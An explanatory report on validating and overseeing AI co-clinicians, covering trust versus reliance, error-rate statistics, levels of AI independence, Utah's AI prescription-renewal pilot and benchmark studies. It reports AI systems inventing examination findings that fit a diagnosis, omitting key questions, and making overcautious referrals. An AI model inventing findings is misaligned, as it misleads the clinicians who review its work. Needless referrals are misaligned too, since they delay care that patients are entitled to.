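# Validating and Overseeing Human-AI Clinical Teams in Hospitals and Telemedicine

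## What a human-AI clinical team is and what trusting it means

Hospitals and telemedicine companies now use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of the work that a doctor or nurse used to do alone. These systems can ask a patient about symptoms, propose a diagnosis, check a treatment plan or draft a message to the patient. Many run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text that can converse, summarise and reason about a case. An AI co-clinician is a system that does part of the clinical work on a case, with clinicians or directly with patients, under a clinician's authority. A human-AI clinical team consists of the clinicians, the AI and the procedure that joins them. The definition includes the procedure because it determines who sees what, in which order, and who can still change it.

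*Enabling a new model for healthcare with AI co-clinician* (Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli, 2026), a research announcement from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, proposes "triadic care", in which an AI joins the patient and clinician in what medicine has long treated as a two-person consultation. The AI helps the patient under the physician's clinical authority. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes the same three-way relationship for diagnosis, with information passing in both directions between each pair.

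### One consultation

A hypothetical virtual urgent-care service handles 1,000 consultations a day. One evening a 58-year-old woman opens its app and types that she has had a burning pain under her breastbone for three days. The AI takes her history, asking about the pain, her past illnesses and her medicines. She answers that meals make the pain worse, and adds that she also gets it when climbing the stairs to her flat.

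The AI then writes a summary for the clinician: burning pain, three days, worse after eating. It proposes acid reflux as the diagnosis and drafts a plan, namely a medicine that lowers stomach acid and a visit to her own doctor if the pain lasts another two weeks. A clinician opens this draft, with the full conversation underneath, and approves, changes or rejects it. Only then does the patient see any advice. (This is asynchronous oversight, one of several forms of supervision.)

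Pain that comes on with effort can come from the heart. A clinician who noticed the stairs would want a heart tracing and a blood test that evening. The draft therefore contains a serious error, meaning a wrong or missing statement or action that could cause a patient significant harm if nobody corrects it. The error arose in summarizing the conversation, so a clinician who reads only the summary will see a consistent case of reflux. If the AI had not asked what brings the pain on and the woman had not mentioned the stairs, the conversation would not reveal the problem either, and the clinician would have to notice that the question was missing.

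Clinicians can also introduce errors. The AI might correctly urge an emergency visit, but the clinician might think this overcautious and tone it down. A clinician might also mistype a dose while correcting it.

### Why the team is the unit to evaluate

An accuracy figure for the AI describes its draft before a clinician reviews it. The reviewed version, which is what the patient receives, can be much more or much less accurate.

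An accurate AI does no good if people ignore it. AHRQ opens its brief on diagnostic teams with the scenario of Ms. Hopkins, a 72-year-old with high blood pressure whose smart watch warned her three times in a month of an abnormal heart rhythm. She felt nothing, did not believe a watch could diagnose heart problems, and did not call her doctor. Her heart tracing at the next check-up was normal, but some rhythm disorders come and go, so the scenario leaves open whether the watch was right. If it was, she made the same mistake as a clinician who rejects an AI's correct advice, which is known as under-reliance.

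The opposite mistake is over-reliance, or following the advice when it is wrong, and even careful people make it. In a separate discussion of AI in clinical work, AHRQ describes how clinicians go from making decisions to reviewing the AI's output as its "final filter." Research on other kinds of automation gives reasons to doubt that filter. People monitor a machine less well the more reliable it is. A plausible first diagnosis makes less common alternatives harder to think of, and clinicians scrutinize an output less when it matches what they already suspected. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, grows under time pressure, which is a problem because services often buy these tools to save time. AHRQ describes these mechanisms but gives no rates, so a clinic would have to measure how strongly they affect its own work.

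A more accurate AI can leave patients worse off if it leads clinicians to miss more errors. Suppose that 10 in every 100 of the AI's drafts contain a serious error and clinicians catch 8 of them, so 2 get through. The service then installs a better AI, with errors in only 5 drafts per 100. Clinicians now go longer without finding an error, so they check less closely and catch only 1. Four errors get through, twice as many as before, and testing the AI alone would not have revealed the increase.

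In 2012 the Institute of Medicine proposed five principles for effective human teams: shared goals, clear roles, mutual trust, effective communication, and measurable processes and outcomes. AHRQ extends these to teams of patient, clinician and AI. A manager can check most of them. In AHRQ's example of a wearable device that watches for falls, the patient agrees to wear it, the AI sends daily summaries and alerts, and the clinician combines these with the examination and the patient's preferences. The clinician must also make sure that everyone's role is clear. Good communication includes sending outputs when people can deal with them and in manageable amounts. The team's effectiveness is measured against the goals it agreed at the start.

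Mutual trust is harder to apply to a team that includes an AI. AHRQ describes the AI's side of this trust by saying that it "relies on" people to wear the device, order the tests and interpret the output, which only means that it will not work unless they do. AHRQ also calls the AI a team member capable of understanding, relating and collaborating. The team can be evaluated as one unit without assuming that the AI has these abilities. But patients and clinicians do ask whether they can trust the AI, and philosophers disagree about whether that question makes sense.

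### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of whoever is trusted (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Trust*). One can exist without the other. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) describes the case of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years with no medical qualification. Her patients presumably trusted her, though she did not deserve it. Reliance requires less than trust. To rely on something is to act on the supposition that it will happen, possibly with private doubts. Reliance can therefore be seen in behaviour. A clinician who approves the AI's draft unchanged has relied on it, whatever she felt about it.

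Most philosophers think that trust is reliance plus something more. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier argued that the extra element is dependence on another's good will. Trust, unlike reliance, leaves one open to betrayal. In one of her examples, people may have to keep using a shop after somebody has poisoned food on its shelves, and may count on the new security guards to frighten off the poisoner. They still rely, but they no longer trust. In another, Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had made them no commitment.

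*Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) applies the distinction between reliance and trust to medicine. A burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday relies on her to do it again, but it would be odd to say that he trusts her. A patient in pain who goes to his doctor of 15 years does trust her. Hatherley argues that people can rely on an AI but not trust it, because it has no good will or any other motive and nobody can sensibly blame it. If it misses a fatal disease, people hold the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital responsible. This would matter little if AI were just another instrument, like a stethoscope. But if it comes to outperform doctors, then doctors ought to defer to it, and patients will end up depending on something that cannot care about them or be held responsible for what happens to them.

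Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, replies that it doesn't matter if an AI is untrustworthy, because patients mostly want accurate and consistent results. Mainz compares faulting an AI for this to faulting a vintage sports car for not loving its owner back. Mainz also denies that trust creates obligations at all. A dying patient may trust his doctor to hide from his wife that a transfusion from their daughter would save him, and it is hard to believe that his trust alone obliges the doctor to keep silent. The example is a good one, but it doesn't remove the asymmetry that worried Hatherley, because clinicians owe duties to patients by virtue of their role, whether or not patients trust them, and an AI owes none.

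Other philosophers define trust more loosely. *Intentional machines*, a 2022 paper by Starke and colleagues, defends trust in medical AI by arguing that a system carries its makers' intentions, so one can ask about its intentions as well as its reliability and competence. Durán and Pozzi doubt that such minimal agency can bear responsibility. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, C. Thi Nguyen points out that climbers who say they trust a rope mean that they have stopped thinking about whether it is reliable. Ferrario and Loi, in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022), similarly treat trust as reliance with little or no monitoring. Durán and Pozzi object to such views because it is unclear why unmonitored reliance should count as more than reliance.

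A clinician who trusted the AI in this sense, however, would no longer review it. Ferrario and Loi accept the apparent paradox that the public can trust the AI only if it can trust the AI's users not to trust the AI completely. The patient then trusts the clinician and the AI as a team, the "AI-user dyad".

Another reply is that the people who build the AI are the ones being trusted. In *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, Nickel (2022) proposes an account in which clinicians give the AI discretionary authority over some medical questions and its builders take on the resulting obligations. This makes someone responsible who can bear responsibility, but builders cannot foresee everything an adaptive system will do and, as *AI and Its Shifting Roles in the Therapeutic Relationship* (2026) observes, patients will almost never meet them.

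Interviews suggest that patients and doctors reason in much this way. In *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* (2025), patients based their trust in the AI on good past experiences with health professionals and on those professionals' accountability. The German trainees in general practice interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026) agreed that "The LLM said so" is not a justification. They also described feeling relieved when the LLM gave an assessment, though their responsibility stayed the same, and several thought this difference between feeling and responsibility could be misleading. These qualitative studies cannot show how common such views are.

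Hatherley seems right that nobody can hold an AI to account, and Mainz seems right that this is no reason to refuse a reliable one. Both can be true if the organisation treats the AI as something to rely on within limits it has tested, and keeps people in the team who answer to the patient. This works only if those people actually check the AI's output.

### From trust to error rates

An organisation can therefore replace "can we trust it?" with questions about a stated task: how often the team errs, who notices, how quickly, and who may stop the AI. In the case of the woman with the burning pain, the AI's draft could be the same and the result would still depend greatly on whether the clinician noticed the error before the advice went out, a pharmacist noticed it the next morning, or a hospital noticed it a week later. The organisation also needs to name someone with the authority to stop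 the AI, such as a duty doctor who can switch it off that night without asking anyone.

Answering the first two takes some basic statistics. Sensitivity is the share of cases with a problem that a check picks out. Specificity is the share of cases without the problem that it leaves alone. The clinician's review is a check of this kind, and the problem it looks for is a serious error in the draft. With 10 bad drafts in 100, of which the clinician stops 8, sensitivity is 80%. If she rightly leaves 81 of the 90 sound drafts alone, specificity is 90%. Her nine needless changes cost time, and suppose that one of them introduces a serious error of its own. Then 3 patients in 100 receive advice with a serious error in it, the two that she missed and the one that she added. This 3% is the residual error rate, the share of cases in which a serious error remains after review. (The formulas for reliance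 itself come with the measurement of trust.)

All such figures are imprecise when samples are small, and a confidence interval shows by how much. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated samples. If a reviewer catches 8 of 10 errors, the interval runs from 44% to 97%, so the result is consistent with a reviewer who misses half of all errors.

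In a real example, Karthikesalingam and colleagues report that their AI co-clinician made no critical error in 97 of 98 realistic primary care queries. One failure in 98 is about 1%, with a confidence interval from roughly 0.03% to 5.6%. If drafts in the urgent-care service failed at those rates, 1,000 consultations a day would produce one bad draft every four days at the lower end and about 55 a day at the upper. Ten failures in 980 would give the same 1% with a much narrower interval, 0.5% to 1.9%. Even that interval would account only for sampling error, not for the difference between a curated clinical question and what a frightened person types at home.

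Even with narrow intervals on all these figures, a service can't decide whether to switch the AI on until someone sets an acceptable residual error rate. Comparing the team with clinicians working alone helps, but someone must still decide whether "no worse than before" is good enough, and how many needless emergency visits are acceptable for each heart attack caught early. Averages also hide which patients the errors affect. AHRQ cites a widely used algorithm that recommended extra help for White patients more often than for sicker Black patients. Durán and Pozzi describe a generally reliable system that wrongly classifies a cancer patient as healthy. The system still counts as reliable, but it is not obvious that his doctors may keep relying on it as before.

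The four questions also don't settle who should choose the limit. It could be the medical director, the company's owners, a regulator or the patients themselves. AHRQ says the team's goals should start from the patient's values, with clinicians responsible for making sure they do. In a service of this size, though, someone will have set the acceptable rate long before the woman with the burning pain opens the app, probably without consulting patients like her.

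## Deciding what the AI may do and how independently

A deployer first needs a written statement of the AI's intended use, covering the task, patients, users and setting. Error rates mean little without one, because an AI that rarely errs on adults with sore throats may often err on infants with fever. The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, has a policy, reprinted in Tyroch's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), that it wants developers to disclose the intended use, population, setting and limitations before a purchase. The deployer should still write its own version, since the developer doesn't know who will take over when the AI fails.

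For the hypothetical urgent-care service, it could read:

> The AI takes a typed history from adults with a new complaint and drafts a summary, a diagnosis and a plan. It does not serve children, pregnant women or anyone who left hospital in the past 30 days. Patients who report fainting, trouble breathing or thoughts of suicide go straight to the duty clinician. The AI uses the patient's answers and the service's records. It has no examination findings, heart tracing or hospital notes. Its drafts go only to the service's doctors and nurse practitioners, who approve, change or reject each one before the patient receives advice. If the AI is down for more than five minutes, clinicians take histories themselves, starting with the most urgent patients. The service will compare the human-AI team with its clinicians working without the AI, using 1,000 consultations from the three months before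 launch.

An exclusion works only if something detects the cases it covers. The woman with the burning pain did not type "chest pain", so a rule that searched for that phrase would have missed her.

The sentence about downtime also needs a calculation of how many patients clinicians can see without the AI. For example, if a consultation takes a clinician 12 minutes alone and 5 minutes with the AI's draft, a service that sees 1,000 patients a day with the AI needs about 83 clinician-hours. If it has cut its staff to that level, it can see only about 415 patients a day when the AI fails.

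Whether an AI seems acceptable can depend on what it is compared with. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares an AI that renews prescriptions with current practice, in which covering clinicians often approve requests from a queue with little individual review and Utah pharmacists may give an emergency refill from dispensing records alone. By that standard, an AI without the patient's full medical record looks ordinary, but it looks careless compared with a doctor who reads the whole record. The office acknowledges that the comparison is incomplete, because a pharmacist talks to patients face to face and may remember them, and because missing records matter most in long-term illness.

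### Levels of independence

An organisation should set the AI's level of independence separately for each task, since the same AI may be fit to renew prescriptions for one drug but not to advise on another.

| Level | Clinical example | What can go wrong | Evidence to require first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | A hospital runs a predictor of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and hides its scores from ward staff | The AI flags a patient whom staff have missed, and nobody sees the flag | Accuracy on past cases; a privacy review |
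| Advice on request | A doctor asks an LLM what could cause a rash | She words the question so that the answer confirms her guess | Accuracy on the hospital's own live cases during silent running |
| Unprompted warning | Software warns a prescriber that ibuprofen adds to the bleeding risk of a blood thinner | Staff dismiss a true warning among many false ones, or take silence as an all-clear | The number of false warnings for each true one among local patients |
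| Draft for approval | The urgent-care AI drafts a diagnosis and plan | The clinician approves a plausible draft that is wrong | The share of serious errors that clinicians catch at working speed; the residual error rate |
| Action with later review | The AI renews a prescription and a doctor checks it afterwards | The patient takes the drug before the doctor finds the error | A low rate of serious error before anyone corrects the AI; proof that staff can reverse a mistake in time |
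| Action without review | The AI renews a blood-pressure drug and no clinician looks at the case | One fault reaches many patients | A long record of reviewed actions; reliable handover of hard cases; a tested way to stop the AI |

How often an AI's warnings are right depends on local numbers, such as how common the condition is. If 10 of 1,000 patients have a condition, an AI with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity will correctly flag 9 of them and wrongly flag about 99 people who don't have it, so only one warning in 12 will be right.

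The biggest step is from drafting to acting, because good results for a team that reviews the AI's drafts don't carry over to an AI that acts before review. Suppose 5% of drafts contain a serious error, and reviewers stop 80% of those and add none of their own. Serious errors then reach patients in 1% of cases. If the AI acts before anyone reviews its work, the rate is 5%.

Checking a sample of cases afterwards protects patients even less. If doctors review 5% of cases, they will see, on average, one in 20 of the patients affected by a fault. If the fault occurs in one case per 500, they can expect to see it about once in every 10,000 cases.

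For some tasks, the AI should never be given more independence. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is more reluctant to test an AI when its possible mistakes are more serious and less reversible, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Under the AMA policy that Tyroch reprints, a physician's judgment should likewise come in earlier as the potential for harm increases.

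### Hazards and thresholds

A hazard list turns "what can go wrong" into something specific enough to test. Clinicians, a pharmacist, an engineer and ideally a patient follow one consultation from the first message to the follow-up. At each step they ask what would happen if a piece of information were missing, wrong, late or in the wrong patient's record. They rate severity as if nobody caught the failure, then write down who would catch it. Three rows for the urgent-care service might be:

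| Failure | Cause | Severity | Who would notice | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The summary omits pain on climbing stairs, and the draft proposes reflux | The AI shortens the history to fit its diagnosis | Heart attack or death | The clinician, if she reads the conversation | A separate check searches the conversation for pain on effort and blocks approval until the clinician responds |
| The draft suggests ibuprofen to a patient who takes the blood thinner apixaban | The AI did not ask about medicines from other doctors | Major bleeding | Possibly nobody, since patients can buy ibuprofen without a prescription | The app requires an answer about blood thinners before the AI can suggest a painkiller |
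| A clinician changes correct emergency advice to "see your doctor this week" | She has seen many false alarms | Death or lasting disability | Nobody before the patient reads it | A second clinician must agree before anyone lowers the urgency |

The second and third rows need attention first, because nobody is in a position to notice an error there. If the fourth column lists the same reviewer in every row, the service has only one safeguard, and it will be weakest when the service is busiest.

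The service then sets acceptance thresholds, the results that the team must reach before the AI gets more independence. Each threshold needs a measure, a rule for counting, a number and a consequence for missing it. The service must write down all four before testing starts, because people who have spent a year on a project can usually find a reason to accept its results. Choosing the measure after testing also makes it easier for a poor system to pass by luck. If the system has a 10% chance of passing each of five independent measures, it has a 41% chance of passing at least one, which could then be reported as the main result.

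The urgent-care service might require the whole 95% confidence interval for its residual error rate to lie below 1%. It would also need a limit on unnecessary emergency visits, since a team could meet the first threshold by sending every patient to hospital. To meet the 1% threshold, the service would need to test about 370 cases if the team made no serious errors, and about 555 if it made one.

### Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewal

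Utah has given an AI independence in stages and published much of the paperwork. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules to test a product. In October 2025 the office signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions, and the service went live in January 2026. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that state and federal law don't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

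The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which was signed despite its title, allows the AI to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a drug or change a treatment plan. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label or bottle, and the AI checks Surescripts, a database of dispensing records, for a newer prescription. It then asks about the drug's effect, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness.

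The agreement lists 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, asthma, diabetes and depression, and excludes controlled substances. The state has since removed flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a headache drug. Officials argued in their memorandum that full medical records would add only modest safety because the list already left out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But in the same memorandum they proposed requiring blood tests for chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug on the list, and for apixaban, so the list evidently had not left out all such drugs.

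The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also proposed asking, before every renewal of apixaban or two similar drugs, about signs of bleeding, new use of aspirin or ibuprofen-type painkillers, and recent or planned procedures. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The second row of the hazard list above covers the same hazard, with almost the same safeguard.

The original agreement required physicians to review the AI's decisions for the first 250 patients before any prescription reached a pharmacy, those for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, and then 5–10% of renewals each month. The state later changed the first step. Each group of medications now needs its own 250 reviewed prescriptions, and the office's approval, before it can advance. This was a real improvement because, under the original rule, only 10 of the first 250 prescriptions might have been for blood thinners.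 Even if none of those 10 had gone wrong, the true error rate for blood thinners could have been as high as 31%.

The AI must hand a case to a physician when the case falls outside guidelines or is too complex, when information conflicts, when the patient may be having a complication from the drug, or when there is a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

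In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found renewal appropriate. The AI referred the remaining 28% of requests to physicians, who considered 31% of these referrals overcautious. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent evaluation.

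It is hard to say whether 91% is a pass because the Doctronic agreement lists agreement with physicians as a benchmark but gives no figure. Legion Health, which has a similar agreement for psychiatric drugs, must exceed 98% in its first 250 requests and 99% in the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic's 91% would fail that test, as would its 97%, which also rests on a more generous counting rule. Utah officials offered another standard in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reporting that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other. This comparison is sensible but would be more convincing if the state had chosen it in advance.

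Agreement with physicians also does not guarantee that the AI was right. The physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a new medicine, both could be wrong. However, about three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst.

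In August 2026, physicians were still reviewing every renewal in advance. Meanwhile, Utah has approved three new pilots with other companies that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*).

### The dispute over AI prescribing

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot, which they had learned of only after it went live. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust doses and look for side effects, and that without this people may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Officials refused the next day. They said in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was reviewing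 every decision, but this answers the board's objection only during the pilot's first phase.

The AMA's position is not uniform. In March 2026 Roxanne Tyroch, a physician, introduced a resolution asking it to draft model legislation against AI as a "prescriptive or care management substitute for a physician". The policies that the AMA announced after its annual meeting are broader and less strict. They support AI as an assistive tool and oppose it as an autonomous decision-maker, but the American Medical Association's *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*, which announced them, covers decision support and insurance decisions and does not mention prescribing. In October the AMA published a framework on agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out tasks on its own. Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, reports that the framework's central idea is that AI must earn clinical authority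 through evidence. The framework also includes four questions to guide liability and licensing. Its principle could in theory allow AI to replace a prescriber if the evidence were good enough, which Tyroch's resolution would rule out regardless of the evidence.

Supporters of the pilot say it can improve access and lower costs. One estimate in the state's memorandum is that about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and new patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment. An AI renewal can take minutes and costs the patient $4, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Officials also cite an estimate that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. The pilot could prevent only some of these deaths. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting a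 prescription, a figure that includes drugs people can't afford. After three months, the state had no robust evidence of benefit and had left most of those measurements for later phases. Much of the saving in doctors' time will also come only after they stop reviewing every renewal, so the cost argument applies mainly to later phases, for which there is the least evidence.

Some doctors go further and argue that keeping humans in the loop may lead to worse outcomes. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* describes a *JAMA* opinion article making this case, co-written by the former White House adviser Zeke Emanuel. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, replied that physicians "have to be in the loop". Utah's published figures can't settle the question, because they use the physician's decision as the standard and so count every disagreement against the AI. To settle it, the state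 would have to follow patients after renewals with and without review, and count the bleeds, hospital admissions and missed doses in each group.

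## Testing the AI before it affects care

A service can test an AI in five ways before it affects anyone's care: give it exam questions, have experts score its answers to realistic cases, have actors consult it, run it on past records, or run it on live cases without showing anyone the output. The later tests generally cost more and come closer to real care, so it makes sense to do them in this order and stop if the AI fails.

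### Exam questions and expert scoring

Exam questions test knowledge. RxQA, for example, has 600 questions about drug ingredients, interactions and doses, all checked by licensed pharmacists. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests* reports that primary care doctors got 48.3% right from memory and 61.3% with reference books. Google DeepMind's AI co-clinician got 73.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with web search got 72.7%. On open-ended versions of the questions, which are closer to what doctors ask at work, the co-clinician scored 95.0% for quality and GPT-5.4 scored 90.9%. But exam questions already contain the facts that matter, so they don't test whether the AI would ask for them. A question about the woman with the burning pain would be easy because it would mention the stairs.

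Expert scoring uses messier cases and measures harm as well as correctness. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test from 100 real electronic consultations, in which a doctor writes to a specialist for advice. They listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take in these cases, such as ordering a urine culture or starting an antibiotic. Specialists then rated each action's benefit against its harm, and how severe the harm could be. An AI makes an error of commission if it recommends a harmful action, and an error of omission if it leaves out a necessary one.

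In tests of 20 LLMs and four clinical AI tools that look up medical sources, following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37%, so the worst system lowered the rate by only about a third. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which are harder to catch in review because a clinician can see a wrong dose in a draft but has to think of a missing test herself. *IatroBench* (2026) found the same pattern in six models, although one of them, Claude Opus, also did the grading.

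Wu and colleagues also had physicians write 1,000 variants of the cases, changing details that should not affect the advice. Every model did worse on these. A service that writes its own test cases should therefore include several wordings of each.

The scorers need to look for harm directly. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a study in Kenyan clinics where an LLM's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but harmful recommendations appeared in 7.8% of encounters.

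### What one error in 98 means

Google DeepMind tested its AI co-clinician with an adapted version of NOHARM and published the results in April 2026. Karthikesalingam and colleagues collected 98 primary care queries from various sources. A panel of experienced physicians refined the queries and decided what a good answer to each had to include and avoid. Physicians who compared answers without knowing their source preferred the AI co-clinician to an existing clinical AI tool by 67 to 26, and to GPT-5.4 by 63 to 30, with five ties each time. The AI co-clinician made one critical error in the 98 cases. That count is more useful for a safety decision than the preferences, because physicians may prefer an answer for its clear style.

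If the true error rate were 5.6%, the upper end of the confidence interval given earlier, the urgent-care service would get about 55 bad drafts a day. A batch of 98 cases would then contain five or six errors on average, but about one batch in 40 would contain one or none, and Google DeepMind's could have been one of those.

A perfect score would have been less reassuring than it sounds. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is a reasonable upper limit for the true rate after *n* cases without an error. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no errors in 98 cases the limit would be about 3.1%, or 31 bad drafts a day. It takes 300 clean cases to bring the limit down to 10 a day, and 3,000 to bring it down to one. (The 370 clean cases in the earlier example of a threshold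 come from a stricter, two-sided interval, for which the rule is about 3.7/*n*.)

The rule assumes that the test cases resemble the service's own cases, which curated queries do only roughly. It also assumes that errors occur independently. If the 300 test cases are 30 complaints each worded ten ways, they provide much less information than 300 different patients would.

### Simulated consultations

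An AI that takes histories has to choose its own questions, which neither of these tests requires. In a simulated consultation, an actor plays a patient with a known diagnosis and reveals some facts only if asked.

Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, tested the AI co-clinician this way over video. Conversation needs quick replies but careful reasoning takes time, so the system divides the work between two LLM-based agents. The Talker listens, watches and speaks. The Clinical Planner works in the background, tracking symptoms, possible diagnoses and what remains to be done. It sends the Talker instructions, for example to ask about a missing symptom or to guide the patient through an examination.

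Karthikesalingam and colleagues present the Planner as a safeguard that checks that the Talker stays within safe clinical limits. A version without the Planner scored lower in every domain, which shows that the Planner improves consultations but not that it reliably stops unsafe ones.

The study, published in May 2026, had a randomised crossover design. Ten resident physicians played patients in 20 scenarios. In each scenario, the same actor consulted the AI co-clinician, the version of it without the Planner, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime and a primary care physician, in random order, so differences between actors and cases should largely cancel out. A second actor repeated ten of the scenarios, making 120 consultations, 30 for each arm. The actors also scored the consultations. They didn't know which AI they were talking to, but they knew when they were talking to a physician.

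Physicians did better overall. The AI matched them on triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care (both scored 92%), but did worse at detecting red flags, which are signs of a possible emergency (67% against 87%). Google DeepMind emphasised in its announcement that the AI matched or exceeded physicians on 68 of 140 items (seven skills in each of the 20 scenarios). That count includes 49 ties. Physicians scored higher on 72 items and the AI on 19, so physicians matched or exceeded the AI on 121.

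Some of the AI's mistakes would be hard for a reviewing clinician to notice. In a depression case, it did not properly ask about self-harm. It also sometimes reported examination findings that nobody had observed, apparently because they fitted the diagnosis, which Shah and colleagues call "contextual completion". The physicians' fluency varied with their confidence about the condition, but the AI stayed fluent even when it left out important questions.

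Three months later, Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite ranking in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*. They tested AMIE, another Google research system, which has a Talker, a Planner and a Perception Agent. The Talker processes only the last five seconds of video before replying. The Perception Agent processes a longer stretch and keeps a list of visual and audio findings, so the system can still use a cough from the start of the consultation at the end. Running the agents in parallel cut the average delay before a reply from 21.4 seconds with the earlier architecture to 2.6 seconds.

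| | AI co-clinician, May 2026 | AMIE by video, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 20 | 100 |
| Consultations | 120, in four arms | 300, in three arms |
| Physicians tested | 3 | 10 |
| Who played the patients | 10 resident physicians | 15 professional actors |
| Who scored | The residents who played the patients | 20 other physicians, plus ratings from the actors |
| Examination: AI, physicians | 51%, 73% | 74%, 47% |
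| Communication: AI, physicians | 75%, 92% | 85%, 68% |
| Treatment: AI, physicians | 69%, 88% | 79%, 67% |

AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 91% of scenarios, compared with 77% for the physicians. When any of the first three diagnoses counted, the rates were 98% and 90%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. On checklists written for each scenario, AMIE scored 83% overall and the physicians 68%. Consultations took about nine minutes in both groups.

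The August study is a better test than the May study because it had independent scorers, five times as many scenarios, and patients with no disease, whom the May study left out. The claim that physicians do better than the best AI in simulated video consultations is no longer accurate.

But the two studies can't show how much the AI improved in three months, because they used different physicians, scenarios and checklists, and the physicians' examination score was 26 points lower in August than in May. Nagda and colleagues note that the August physicians often asked questions instead of guiding the patient through an examination, and that it is unclear how much such examinations add. In their study, a text-only version of AMIE diagnosed about as accurately as the video version. AMIE's large lead on the examination checklist may therefore overstate the benefit to patients.

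The result on rapport is also weaker than Google's summary suggests. In that summary, *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*, Palepu and Schaekermann (2026) write that the actors rated AMIE favourably on rapport compared with physicians. In the paper, the physicians scored higher on rapport, though the difference was not significant, and they had to keep their cameras off.

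Nagda and colleagues say that AMIE is not ready for clinical use. In separate automated tests it scored 24% on recognising tremor, 29% on emotional state and 3% on nystagmus, an involuntary movement of the eyes. The scorers also noted consultations in which it gave no advice about red flags. Even if AMIE had made no serious error in its 100 scenarios, the rule of three would allow a true rate of 3%, or 30 patients a day in the urgent-care service. And actors can portray only some conditions. They can't produce a real rash, and they are not frightened about their own health. (Google has already tried the text version with patients in a clinic.)

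### The service's own records

Good results elsewhere don't guarantee good results locally. The best-known example is a sepsis prediction model from Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan checked it against 38,455 hospitalisations, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. According to a summary by NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%, while sending alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations. Only about one in eight hospitalisations with an alert involved sepsis.

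The disagreement with Epic was partly about what counted as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but used a definition of sepsis based on billing codes that was imprecise and of little clinical use. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise after a doctor had already suspected an infection.

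Later studies found that the sepsis prediction model's performance varied greatly between hospitals. They measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range from 0.47 to 0.83.

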